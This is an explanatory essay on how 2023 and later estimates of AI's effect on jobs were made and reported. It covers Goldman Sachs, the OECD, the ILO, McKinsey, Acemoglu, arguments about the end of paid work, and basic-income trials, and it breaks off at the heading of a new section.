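On 26 March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and two colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, the source of that year's best-known figure on AI and jobs.

"The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth", a 2023 Goldman Sachs paper, started from 39 work activities that the US database O\*NET rates for each occupation. Drawing on earlier studies, it classed 13 as open to automation by AI, including getting information, scheduling and administrative work. O\*NET grades the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7, and the paper assumed that AI could do these 13 up to level 4. In administrative work, level 4 is completing tax forms for a small business, and level 6 is running staff benefits for a large computer sales company. The paper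 then weighted activities by importance and difficulty to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could replace. It assumed that AI could replace none of the work in jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour.

This method produced an estimate that AI could automate a quarter of all work in the United States. The share was 46 per cent in office and administrative support and 44 per cent in legal work, but only 6 per cent in construction. The national figure ranged from about 15 to 35 per cent under other assumptions about AI's capabilities.

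To estimate the effect on jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed "for illustration" that AI would replace jobs with at least 50 per cent of their weighted tasks exposed, complement those with 10 to 49 per cent, and have no effect on the rest. That gave 7 per cent of US jobs replaced, 63 per cent complemented and 30 per cent unaffected. A paralegal job with 51 per cent exposure counts as replaced, although a person still has to do almost half of the work, and one with 48 per cent counts as complemented. The 7 per cent depends on the cut-off as much as on what AI can do, and lowering the cut-off to 40 per cent would raise it.

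"The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth", a 2023 Goldman Sachs report, estimated that AI could automate 18 per cent of work worldwide and expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. A full-time equivalent is the amount of work in one full-time job, and it can be made up of parts of many people's jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four people, that would be one full-time equivalent, and all four might keep their jobs. At the same rate, 300 million full-time equivalents would be spread across 1.2 billion people.

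Hatzius and colleagues did not show how they got from 18 per cent to 300 million, so the most quoted number in the debate is one of the hardest to check. About 3.4 billion people had work in 2023, and 18 per cent of that is about 600 million. Since 300 million is 18 per cent of about 1.7 billion, they probably left out some countries or kinds of work.

The US figures vary widely depending on what is counted. About 161 million Americans had jobs in 2023. A quarter of their work is equivalent to about 40 million full-time jobs, but under the 50 per cent rule AI would replace only about 11 million jobs. Hatzius and colleagues then assumed that most of those 11 million people would find other jobs that were only slightly less productive. They therefore assumed, rather than estimated, that few people would be left permanently without work.

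They did see a danger in the short run. If AI displaced workers faster than it created new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had found for earlier technology since the 1980s, its direct effect could at first be to reduce demand for labour. They expected AI to raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, but only after about half of businesses had adopted it. They thought anything from 0.3 to 3 points was plausible, and considered all these effects so uncertain that they left them out of the bank's main economic forecasts.

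### How "exposed" became "lost"

Journalists changed the meaning of these figures in small steps. BBC News kept the word "equivalent" in its headline on the Goldman Sachs report but wrote that AI could "replace" 300 million jobs, rather than expose them to automation. Forbes went further, stating in its headline that Goldman Sachs predicted 300 million jobs would be lost or degraded.

News coverage also changed the meaning of an OECD figure in July 2023. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of the OECD's yearly report on employment, Green (2023) wrote that the occupations at highest risk of automation accounted for 27 per cent of jobs in member countries. That figure covered robots and other machines as well as AI, and the chapter's subtitle was "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)". A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post (2023) tied those jobs to "the coming artificial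 intelligence revolution", and Asia Business Daily (2023) titled its article *OECD Warns "27% of Jobs at Risk of Disappearing Due to AI"*.

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) complained in *Generative AI and Jobs* that news reports tend to blur the difference between what a technology could automate and what employers actually use it for. Their example was Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, which people often cited in predictions of doom. The paper is the journal version of their August 2023 study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

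The ILO's study had a better reception. A typical headline, from the German broadcaster DW, was *AI more likely to help workers than take their jobs* (2023). DW quoted a sentence from the ILO saying that most jobs are only partly exposed to automation, so AI is more likely to complement them than to replace them. Hatzius and colleagues had published the same sentence, word for word, five months earlier in the report that led to headlines about 300 million lost jobs.

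Hatzius and colleagues shared the blame with journalists. They put the 300 million figure on the first page and the 50 per cent rule on the ninth, and a chart in their report labelled the most exposed jobs "Likely Replacement". To most readers, "exposed to automation" sounds like a warning, even when the measure includes tasks that workers would be glad to finish in half the time.

### The OECD, the ILO, McKinsey and the World Economic Forum

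The table compares four other figures from 2023. McKinsey is a consulting firm, and the World Economic Forum holds the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Period | Did it predict fewer jobs overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 27% of jobs in member countries | Jobs in the occupations that are easiest to automate with any technology | None; expert ratings from 2021, jobs in 2019 | No, it called the net effect of AI ambiguous |
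| ILO | 2.3% of jobs worldwide, 5.5% in rich countries | Jobs in which generative AI could do nearly all the tasks | None | No |
| McKinsey | 60–70% of working time | Time on activities that generative AI and other existing technology could in theory automate | Half of today's activities automated between 2030 and 2060 | No |
| World Economic Forum | 14 million jobs, or 2% | Jobs that employers expect to cut, minus those they expect to add, for any reason | 2023 to 2027 | Yes |

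The OECD's figure is the least informative of the four as a measure of danger. Asia Business Daily reported that the high-risk occupations were those that use at least 25 of 100 easily automated skills, but Green's chapter defines them as the quarter of occupations that are easiest to automate. A quarter of occupations will usually contain about a quarter of jobs, so on Green's definition the figure would have been close to 27 per cent whether machines could do almost everything or almost nothing. It is still useful for comparing countries, and the share was higher in Hungary and Slovakia than in Luxembourg or the United Kingdom.

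The 27 per cent figure is also of little use for judging ChatGPT's effects, because the experts rated the skills in 2021, before its release. The occupations found to be at highest risk were in construction, farming and fishing, followed closely by production and transport. These are largely the jobs that Eloundou and colleagues found least exposed to language models. Anyone who read in 2023 that AI threatened 27 per cent of jobs and assumed these were mainly office jobs was mistaken.

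The ILO's figure of 2.3 per cent and McKinsey's of 60 to 70 per cent can both be right, because the ILO counted whole jobs and McKinsey counted working time. If AI could take over 65 per cent of everyone's working time but nobody's whole job, McKinsey's method would give 65 per cent and the ILO's would give zero.

Gmyrek and colleagues had GPT-4 score the tasks of 436 occupations for how easily generative AI could automate them. They placed an occupation in the automation group only if nearly all its tasks scored high. If most tasks scored low but a few scored high, they placed it in the augmentation group, where AI would help workers who kept their jobs. This group contained 13 per cent of jobs worldwide. Clerical work was the only broad category with high exposure, and because women hold many clerical jobs, automation was more than twice as likely to affect women as men. In low-income countries,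 only 0.4 per cent of jobs were in the automation group.

A weakness of this method is that GPT-4 supplied both the scores and many of the task descriptions. Gmyrek and colleagues had it write ten typical tasks for each occupation to compare with the official lists. They defended the scoring by citing earlier work in which GPT-4's ratings matched those of AI experts well. The figures from Eloundou and colleagues show that the ratings matched well for whole occupations but less well for single tasks.

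McKinsey published its figure in June 2023 in *The economic potential of generative AI*. It had previously estimated that technology could automate about half of working time, and it raised the estimate because generative AI can handle language. The report was the only exposure study to include dates. Its middle estimate was that employers would have automated half of today's work activities by 2045, about ten years sooner than McKinsey had previously estimated. In a July report on the United States, McKinsey expected about 12 million additional changes of occupation by 2030 but did not expect total employment to fall.

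The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* surveyed 803 companies about their plans rather than estimating exposure, and scaled the answers up to 673 million jobs. The companies expected to create 69 million jobs and cut 83 million by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. They had many reasons, including slow economic growth and high costs. Half expected AI to create jobs, and a quarter expected it to eliminate jobs. Employers know their own plans better than outside researchers do, but a survey of plans does not capture losses like those at Chegg.

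### When automation is worth the money

The 2023 exposure figures left out the cost of replacing a worker with AI. McKinsey considered cost only in estimating when automation would happen, by assuming that employers would automate sooner where wages are high. Employers will not automate a task if the system costs more than the wages it saves, and for many tasks those wages are small.

Svanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, gave the example of a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off, which a camera connected to an AI system could do. In a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, these checks cost about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than building and maintaining the system would. A chain with a thousand bakers would save almost $3 million a year in wages and might well buy one. Svanberg and colleagues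 estimated that, across the US economy, automation would save money on only 23 per cent of tasks that depend on sight, measured by wages.

Acemoglu used that result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He began with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, from which he calculated that tasks accounting for about 20 per cent of the economy were exposed. He then assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years:

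19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6%

So AI would affect less than a twentieth of the economy's tasks in a decade. To turn this into a gain in productivity, he multiplied it by the average saving on each task. Experiments with generative AI suggested a saving of about 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so he put the saving on the total at 14.4 per cent:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to add more than twice that to labour productivity in a single year once adoption was under way. The two estimates start from similar shares of exposed work, 20 and 25 per cent, so they differ mostly on how much of that work employers will hand over to AI and how much they will gain from it.

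Acemoglu was right to include cost, but his 23 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from computer vision systems that a firm had to train for its own purpose and at its own expense. Developers of language models spread that expense over millions of users, so a bakery can use the same chatbot as everyone else. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* also found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024.

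However, the price of the model is often a small part of the total cost. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts also has to connect the model to its files, check the drafts and pay for mistakes. These costs fall more slowly than the price of the model, and for some tasks they may exceed the wages saved. The share of exposed tasks worth automating is probably well above 23 per cent now, though nobody has measured it for the whole economy.

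### How the numbers aged

The 2023 studies described AI at about the level of GPT-4, and some of their assumptions were out of date within a year or two. Ordinary chatbots can now read long documents, look up current facts and work with images, which the raters in 2023 thought would require additional software. In the invented lettings job, at least three of the four E2 tasks would now be E1, and the fourth would join them once the agency connected the chatbot to its files. The lower score would then have risen from 30 to 70 per cent, with no change in the job itself. For office work, the upper scores from 2023 are now a better guide to what AI can do than the middle scores reported in the news.

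For the Goldman Sachs estimate, Hatzius and colleagues ruled out 26 of the 39 activities and all heavily physical jobs in advance. The exposed share of US work therefore rose only from 25 to 27 per cent when they assumed a much more powerful AI, one that could manage tasks of difficulty 6. The excluded activities included thinking creatively and the one under which O\*NET lists programming. As a result, they rated computer and mathematical jobs as 29 per cent exposed, lower than management or social services. Two years later, the bank's economists listed computer programmers among the workers AI was most likely to displace.

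That list appeared in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), which also replaced the 50 per cent rule with a more careful method. Briggs, one of the 2023 team, and Sarah Dong assessed more than 800 occupations by how repetitive the tasks were, how much harm a mistake would do, how closely the tasks depended on one another, and how valuable the exposed tasks were compared with the wages paid. They estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of US workers if firms adopted it widely, or 3 to 14 per cent under other assumptions. If firms only extended AI's existing uses in 2025 to the whole economy, they estimated that 2.5 per cent of jobs would be at risk.

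By October 2026 the estimate had risen. Briggs now expected AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers, mostly during recessions, and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He had already said on a podcast in June that about 9 per cent of workers, or 15 million people over ten years, would be "reallocated to new positions", but in October he described them as displaced.

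| Goldman Sachs estimate | US workers displaced | How the economists reached it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7% | Jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed |
| August 2025 | 6–7% (range 3–14%) | Review of over 800 occupations; AI raises productivity by 15% |
| October 2026 | Up to 9%, plus 3% from slower hiring | AI raises productivity by 15% |

The 2023 and 2025 figures are similar partly by coincidence, since one comes from an arbitrary cut-off and the other from a review of occupations. The rise since 2025 is more meaningful because both later estimates are based on AI raising productivity by 15 per cent. The new figure is higher because the bank expects the same gain to put more people out of work. It does not allow for the possibility that AI has turned out more powerful than the bank expected.

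Even if 9 per cent of workers lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 9 percentage points, because people would lose their jobs at different times and most would find others. In 2025, Briggs and Dong expected AI to raise the rate by only about half a percentage point while firms were adopting it. They found that each extra percentage point of productivity growth from new technology had raised unemployment by about 0.3 points in the past, and that the effect had faded within two years. A productivity gain of 15 per cent over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by about 0.45 points (1.5 × 0.3).

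By the same rule, if the whole gain came within three years, productivity would grow by an extra 5 points a year and unemployment would rise by about 1.5 points, three times as much. Briggs and Dong accept that faster adoption would increase the effect. Their rule is also based on technologies that left displaced workers plenty of other work, and it would fail if AI could do most of that work too.

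## The case that AI would end most paid work

Some people in 2023 expected AI to take over people's current jobs and then the jobs they might move to. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put this bluntly on 2 November in a public conversation in London with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he said. He added that people could still work for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything. Henshall (2023) reports in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* that Sunak was uncomfortable and replied that work gives people meaning.

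Musk offered little argument beyond his expectation that AI would soon be smarter than the smartest human. Economists had already made a more careful case. The British economist Daniel Susskind published the book *A World Without Work* in 2020. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) set out the conditions under which human work would lose its economic value in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. They thought the AI of the time was nowhere near meeting those conditions.

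### Why the past might be a poor guide

Korinek and Juelfs accept the usual history, in which people kept finding work because they still had abilities that machines lacked. Machines replaced human muscle in the 19th century, and people moved to work that needed more thought. Computers then took over repetitive handling of information, and people moved to more varied mental work.

Susskind, much like the task model, describes this history as a contest between displacement and rising demand for people in other tasks. In Susskind (2026), a lecture also called *A World Without Work*, he says that people who worried about automation in the past kept underestimating the rise in demand. But that rise helps workers only while there are tasks that employers would still rather give to people.

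Korinek and Juelfs know of no physical or economic law that reserves any task for people. If the brain is a device that processes information, then a machine with enough computing power, good enough software, and suitable sensors and moving parts could do any work a person does. The machine would have to do the task well enough for someone to pay for it, but it would not have to be conscious.

Susskind adds that economists have a poor record of predicting which tasks machines could never do. His example in a later essay, *What Will Remain for People to Do*, is medical diagnosis. Economists had thought it safe from automation because doctors rely on judgement that they cannot spell out as rules. Engineers got round this by building systems that compare a patient's case with thousands of earlier ones, without copying the doctor's judgement. Frey and Osborne's 2013 list of obstacles to automation,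 which included creative tasks, has proved similarly unreliable.

New tasks, which restore demand for labour in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, would not necessarily help workers. In a passage from his book quoted in Frank Diana's *A World Without Work* (2020), Susskind argues that more of these tasks will also go to machines. The usual hope is that companies will invent tasks for displaced workers because they have become cheap to hire, but if AI can learn any job, it can also learn the new ones, and may do so faster than a 50-year-old who has just lost another job.

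The last part of the argument is that no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, so the cost of the machine sets a ceiling on the wage. In the past, people whose ceiling fell could move to work that no machine could do. If there is no such work, the ceiling applies to everyone and falls as machines get cheaper. Pascual Restrepo, who helped to build the task model, reaches a similar result in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). He concludes that once AI can do all valuable work, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

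Korinek and Juelfs agree that an economy can always create more jobs if wages fall far enough, so their argument does not rely on the lump-of-labour fallacy. They worry that those jobs would not pay enough to live on. The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI can come to do everything, because if it can, the fall in the wage ceiling follows fairly directly.

### A job at fifty pence an hour

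Many economists answer with the theory of comparative advantage, which Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Someone who is worse than others at everything can still do something useful, because the others have more valuable things to do. In Susskind's example, if the footballer Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football and leave the knitting to others.

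The theory of comparative advantage is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 50 technical drawings or 20 customer letters, while a person can produce one drawing or two letters. The machine is better at both, but each letter it writes means two and a half fewer drawings, while each letter the person writes means only half a drawing fewer. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in letters and should write them.

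The pay for that work depends on what a machine costs to rent. At £5 an hour, a machine writes letters for 25p each, so a person who writes two an hour can earn at most 50p an hour. Drawing would pay the person only 10p an hour, because they make one drawing an hour and a machine makes each for 10p. Specialising in letters raises the person's pay fivefold, as the theory predicts, but 40 hours of work still bring in only £20 a week, which is not enough to live on if food and rent cost £240.

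| Rent of a machine per hour (invented) | Machine's cost per letter | Most a person can earn per hour | Pay for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £25 | £50 | £2,000 |
| £60 | £3 | £6 | £240 |
| £5 | 25p | 50p | £20 |

The machine is equally capable in all three rows. In this example a person earns a living only if machines rent for at least £60 an hour, so the scarcity of machines matters as much as their abilities.

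### Workers and horses

In Ricardo's example from 1821, a farmer replaced men with horses. The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief thought that people might now be in the position of horses when tractors replaced them, which he wrote about in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief, 1979). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role as the most important factor in production would shrink as the role of horses had. He argued in 1982 that "past experience cannot serve as a reliable guide" because earlier machines had replaced muscles, while computers were starting to replace the functions of the nervous system. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints the passage.

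A horse's wage is in effect its upkeep. Owners kept horses as long as their work was worth more than this upkeep, and stopped when motor vehicles made the work worth less. The horses were as strong as before and could still pull useful loads. The economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that land for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become too valuable, even though calories were getting cheaper.

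The change from horses to engines also took longer than it may seem in hindsight. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a tractor sales booklet from 1915: "Some horses will always have to be kept." That looked reasonable for decades. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. Engines then replaced horses in almost all productive work.

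Leontief's comparison of workers to horses shows that a long record of useful work does not guarantee future employment, but it is weaker as a forecast. US employment has grown by more than half since he made it, four decades before ChatGPT. People, unlike horses, can also retrain, own the machines that replace them, and vote. Ownership and voting would matter a great deal for what happened to people, though less for what happened to their wages.

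### Korinek's scenarios

Anton Korinek made the argument to economic policymakers in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2023. Korinek (2023) asks whether there is an upper limit to the difficulty of the tasks a human brain can perform. If there is no limit, people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over easier tasks. If there is one, machines that keep improving will eventually pass it and become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

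He did not claim to know which view was right, and described three scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI does | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Automates some mental work; displaced workers move to jobs that are more productive on average | Grows at the usual rate | Rise |
| AGI in 20 years | Can do all human work by about 2043 | Grows much faster | Rise, then collapse as AGI gets close |
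| AGI in five years | Can do all human work by about 2028 | Grows much faster | Rise briefly, then collapse |

Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent, so the combined probability of the two AGI scenarios could be anywhere from just over 20 to just under 90 per cent. He asked governments to prepare for the end of most paid work but did not predict that it would happen.

Wages could rise before the collapse because partial automation can increase demand for the work that still needs people. Suppose machines can do nine of the ten steps in building a house. Houses become cheaper to build, so firms want to build more of them. Every house still needs people for the tenth step, so firms compete for those workers and their pay goes up. Once machines can also do the tenth step, the workers are no longer scarce and their pay falls to the machine's cost. If Korinek is right,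 several years of rising wages would not be evidence that the danger had passed. His view is also hard to test in advance, because wage figures would look similar under business as usual and in the approach to AGI until late.

Barnett (2025) shows in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* how the collapse could happen, and what might prevent it. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

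Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here *L* is the amount of labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which works out as

wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

AI that can replace any worker has the same effect as adding workers, so it increases *L*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 16 per cent of its old level. The wage would not change if capital also grew a hundredfold, or if technology became about 6.3 times as productive.

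Barnett expects AI to speed up both construction and research, so he thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology has physical limits and investment cannot create more land. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance within a century.

### What could keep wages up

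Computing power is the best candidate for a scarce resource that AI needs and people do not. AI runs on chips, and their supply is limited. On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of an amount of computing that could provide either $1,000 worth of medical advice or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor provides only $200 worth of advice in the same time, but using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human keeps the job. Smith does not think cheaper computing would change this. He argues that AI would make society richer, a richer society would want more from AI, and AI's time would remain too valuable for ordinary jobs. He says this outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

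Smith's example depends on the engineering staying valuable. If there were so much computing that its next best use was worth only $20, patients could get $1,000 worth of advice from AI for $20. A human who provides a fifth as much could then charge no more than $4. Smith assumes that the value of computing will rise with its abilities, while Korinek and Barnett think it may not.

Recent figures support Smith for the next few years and Korinek after that. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, so if each did as much in an hour as a person, they would equal roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers. The world has about 3.4 billion workers. The supply of memory chips therefore limits how much human work leading models could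 do, though the same chips could run billions of copies of smaller models.

But the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year since 2023, on tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Korinek and Juelfs had calculated how long a machine that costs $1 billion for each worker it replaces would take to fall to a subsistence cost of $1,000. They assumed that costs halve every two years, so the answer was

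2 · log₂(1,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 40 years

At the rate Epoch AI measured, it would take less than six. Costs in the rest of the economy may not fall that fast. Cheaper AI could also make food and housing cheaper, so a lower wage would buy more. That would help less if AI companies and households were bidding for the same land and energy. Smith shares this worry and favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use.

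Many people would still want to deal with a human, and Korinek and Juelfs call work that survives for this reason "nostalgic". They mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Susskind adds hand-made furniture and chess. Chess was more popular in 2022 than it had been for fifty years, although computers had long been unbeatable at it. He also thinks a dying person may want someone who can feel their suffering, not only recognise it, and he sees no progress towards a machine that can feel it.

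Korinek and Juelfs reply that nostalgic jobs protect workers only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine is better, and can afford to pay. Susskind doubts that people will always prefer a human doctor, however good the alternative becomes. Such jobs can also be scarce. Millions of people play chess, but very few make a living from it. Even if some work always needs a human, wages can collapse when too many people compete to do it. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to switch the machines on each morning. Human labour would be essential, but nearly everyone's labour would be worth almost nothing. Korinek nevertheless conceded in 2023 that nostalgic jobs might sustain demand for workers for ever.

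Korinek defines AGI by intellectual tasks, but in his scenarios he assumes it can do all work, including physical work. An AI that can design a heating system may not be able to install one. The AI company Anthropic modelled a similar gap between cognitive and other work in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In its most extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay for other work grows faster than it otherwise would, and workers move out of cognitive jobs into other ones.

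Those who expect work to end reply that physical jobs will only take longer to automate, because AI can help design and control robots. They are probably right that no physical job is safe for ever. But companies have to build, pay for and maintain each robot, while they can copy software almost at once. For many years, AI could do most office work while people still did most repairs, care and construction, so most paid work would not yet have ended.

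Laws could also preserve some paid work. Parliament can require judges to be human, and voters who were losing their livelihoods would demand much broader protections. Susskind thinks such rules will last only where people believe a human should decide regardless of the results. Where people mainly want good results, better machines will weaken the case for requiring a human. A job that exists only because the law requires it is also partly a way of giving someone an income, which they could receive without working.

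Owning machines or other assets could make low wages matter less, though it would not keep wages up. In the invented example, a person who owned one machine and rented it out around the clock at £5 an hour would receive £840 a week, compared with £20 from writing letters. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because they would have other income, such as investment returns. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument depends on most people owning enough to live on, and many own almost nothing.

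Some critics object that the economy could not function without wages, because companies would have no customers. Korinek and Juelfs answer that owners of capital and people on benefits can buy things too, and that machines could even produce mainly for other machines. The economy could therefore keep running while many people went hungry.

### Income without wages

Musk told Sunak that there would be a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Taylor (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* that Musk expected AI to end all scarcity of goods and services. He compared AI to a genie that grants wishes, and noted that such stories usually end badly. He did not say who would pay the income or why the owners of the AI would agree to it.

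Korinek and Juelfs want either widely shared ownership of capital or public payments to replace wages as wages fall. They would aim benefits at the neediest for as long as most people still earn a living, and would not require recipients to work. They would switch to a basic income once nearly everyone needs support, since there would be little point in checking who does. They think people who dislike their jobs and produce little should be able to stop working first, and that taxes would have to move from wages to things such as land and pollution. In 2023 Korinek suggested that governments start with a small basic income that they could increase if necessary.

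In early 2026 a British minister, Jason Stockwood, called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*.

Cost is the obvious obstacle today. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take more than $3 trillion a year, over two-fifths of current federal spending. Korinek and Juelfs reply that machines able to replace all workers would also produce far more than today's economy, so there would be more to share. But a larger economy would not ensure that a government could tax the machines' owners, who might be few, powerful and free to move abroad. Susskind counts the political power of large technology companies among the main problems of a world with less work.

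### What people did with $1,000 a month

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the largest American test of such payments in 2016 because he thought technology might eliminate traditional jobs and make a basic income necessary, according to CBS News. The research organisation OpenResearch ran the study in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

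| | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| In work at the start | 58% | 59% |
| In work at the end | 72% | 74% |
| Own income in year three, without the payments | $36,278 | $38,167 |
| Own income in year three, with the payments | $48,278 | $38,767 |

These figures come from OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Employment rose in both groups because the study began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were out of work. It rose slightly less among recipients, who were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job in the second and third years and worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. The difference was concentrated among people under 30.

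Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. In their January 2026 revision, they combined surveys with state employment records and found that the payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than they otherwise would have. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not get better jobs, although the money let them search for longer.

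Results from other trials are mixed. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, covers 30 randomised trials with results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large trials are more reliable, since many of the others were small and lost track of many participants. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, concludes in *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income* (2026) that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work rose during the pilots. But in OpenResearch's trial, employment rose by 14 points among recipients and by 15 points in the control group, so a rise during a pilot does not by itself show that the cash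 caused it.

A cut of an hour or two of work a week is a small loss while employers still need workers, and it would be no loss if AI could do the work more cheaply. The trial is therefore most relevant to Korinek's proposal to start small and early. It is weaker evidence about a permanent income for everyone, because recipients knew that the money would stop after three years and that they would need a job again. It also doesn't settle Sunak's worry about meaning, because most recipients had jobs throughout. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but it then fell back to the control group's level.

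## The case that new work would replace the old

Many economists doubted in 2023 that AI would cause mass unemployment. In May, two European research organisations, the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, asked their panel of economists how recent developments in AI would affect unemployment in high-income countries over the next decade. Ilzetzki and Jain (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* that 63 per cent of the 29 who answered expected no effect, 27 per cent expected a rise and two people expected a fall. More than half of the panel had little confidence in their answers.

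CfM and CEPR also asked what the same developments would do to "global economic growth, as they mature over the upcoming decade". Of the 27 who answered, 64 per cent expected growth of 4 to 6 per cent a year, compared with an average of 4 per cent in recent decades, and the rest expected no significant effect. Michael Wickens, of Cardiff Business School and the University of York, thought the number of jobs would stay the same while people worked shorter hours, as they had after earlier inventions. Andrea Ferrero, of the University of Oxford, expected unemployment to rise at first and then fall, perhaps below its old level, but was not sure. Wouter den Haan, of the London School of Economics, worried about workers who would struggle to adapt.

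In the Goldman Sachs report behind the figure of 300 million jobs, Hatzius and colleagues also wrote that new jobs had historically made up for those lost to automation. They expected this to happen again in two ways. AI would create new occupations directly, as information technology had created web designers and digital marketers. It would also make the workers who kept their jobs more productive, and the extra income would pay for more work in services such as health care, education and restaurants.

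### Cheaper products and new spending

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation can raise the demand for labour by making products cheaper. Whether the industry that automates then needs more workers or fewer depends on how much more people buy. Suppose the price falls in proportion to the labour in each unit, and each 1 per cent off the price raises sales by about *e* per cent. Then

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (labour per unit after ÷ labour per unit before)^(1 − e)

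If a machine halves both the labour and the price per unit, and the price elasticity of demand is 2, sales quadruple and the number of jobs doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent and 29 per cent of the jobs disappear. Employment grows only if the elasticity is greater than 1.

Cloth in the 19th century is an example of strong demand. The economist James Bessen writes in the IMF's magazine that power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew (Bessen (2015)). Each yard then took 2 per cent of the old labour, so people had to buy fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers employed. His count of factory weavers leaves out people who had woven by hand at home and lost their trade.

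Demand this strong does not last forever. Once people have enough cloth, a lower price sells little more of it. Textile manufacturing later lost many of its jobs, as farming and mining did. But people who spend less on cloth can spend the difference on something else. Bessen points out that manufacturing and services grew as farm jobs disappeared. US manufacturing then lost 5 million jobs in the three decades to 2012, while other occupations gained more than that.

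In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) objects that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the extra output would be for. If AI made society much richer, people would want to spend the money, and some of what they wanted might still need human work. Korinek and Juelfs would reply that the money might go to machine-made goods instead.

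### Cash machines and bank tellers

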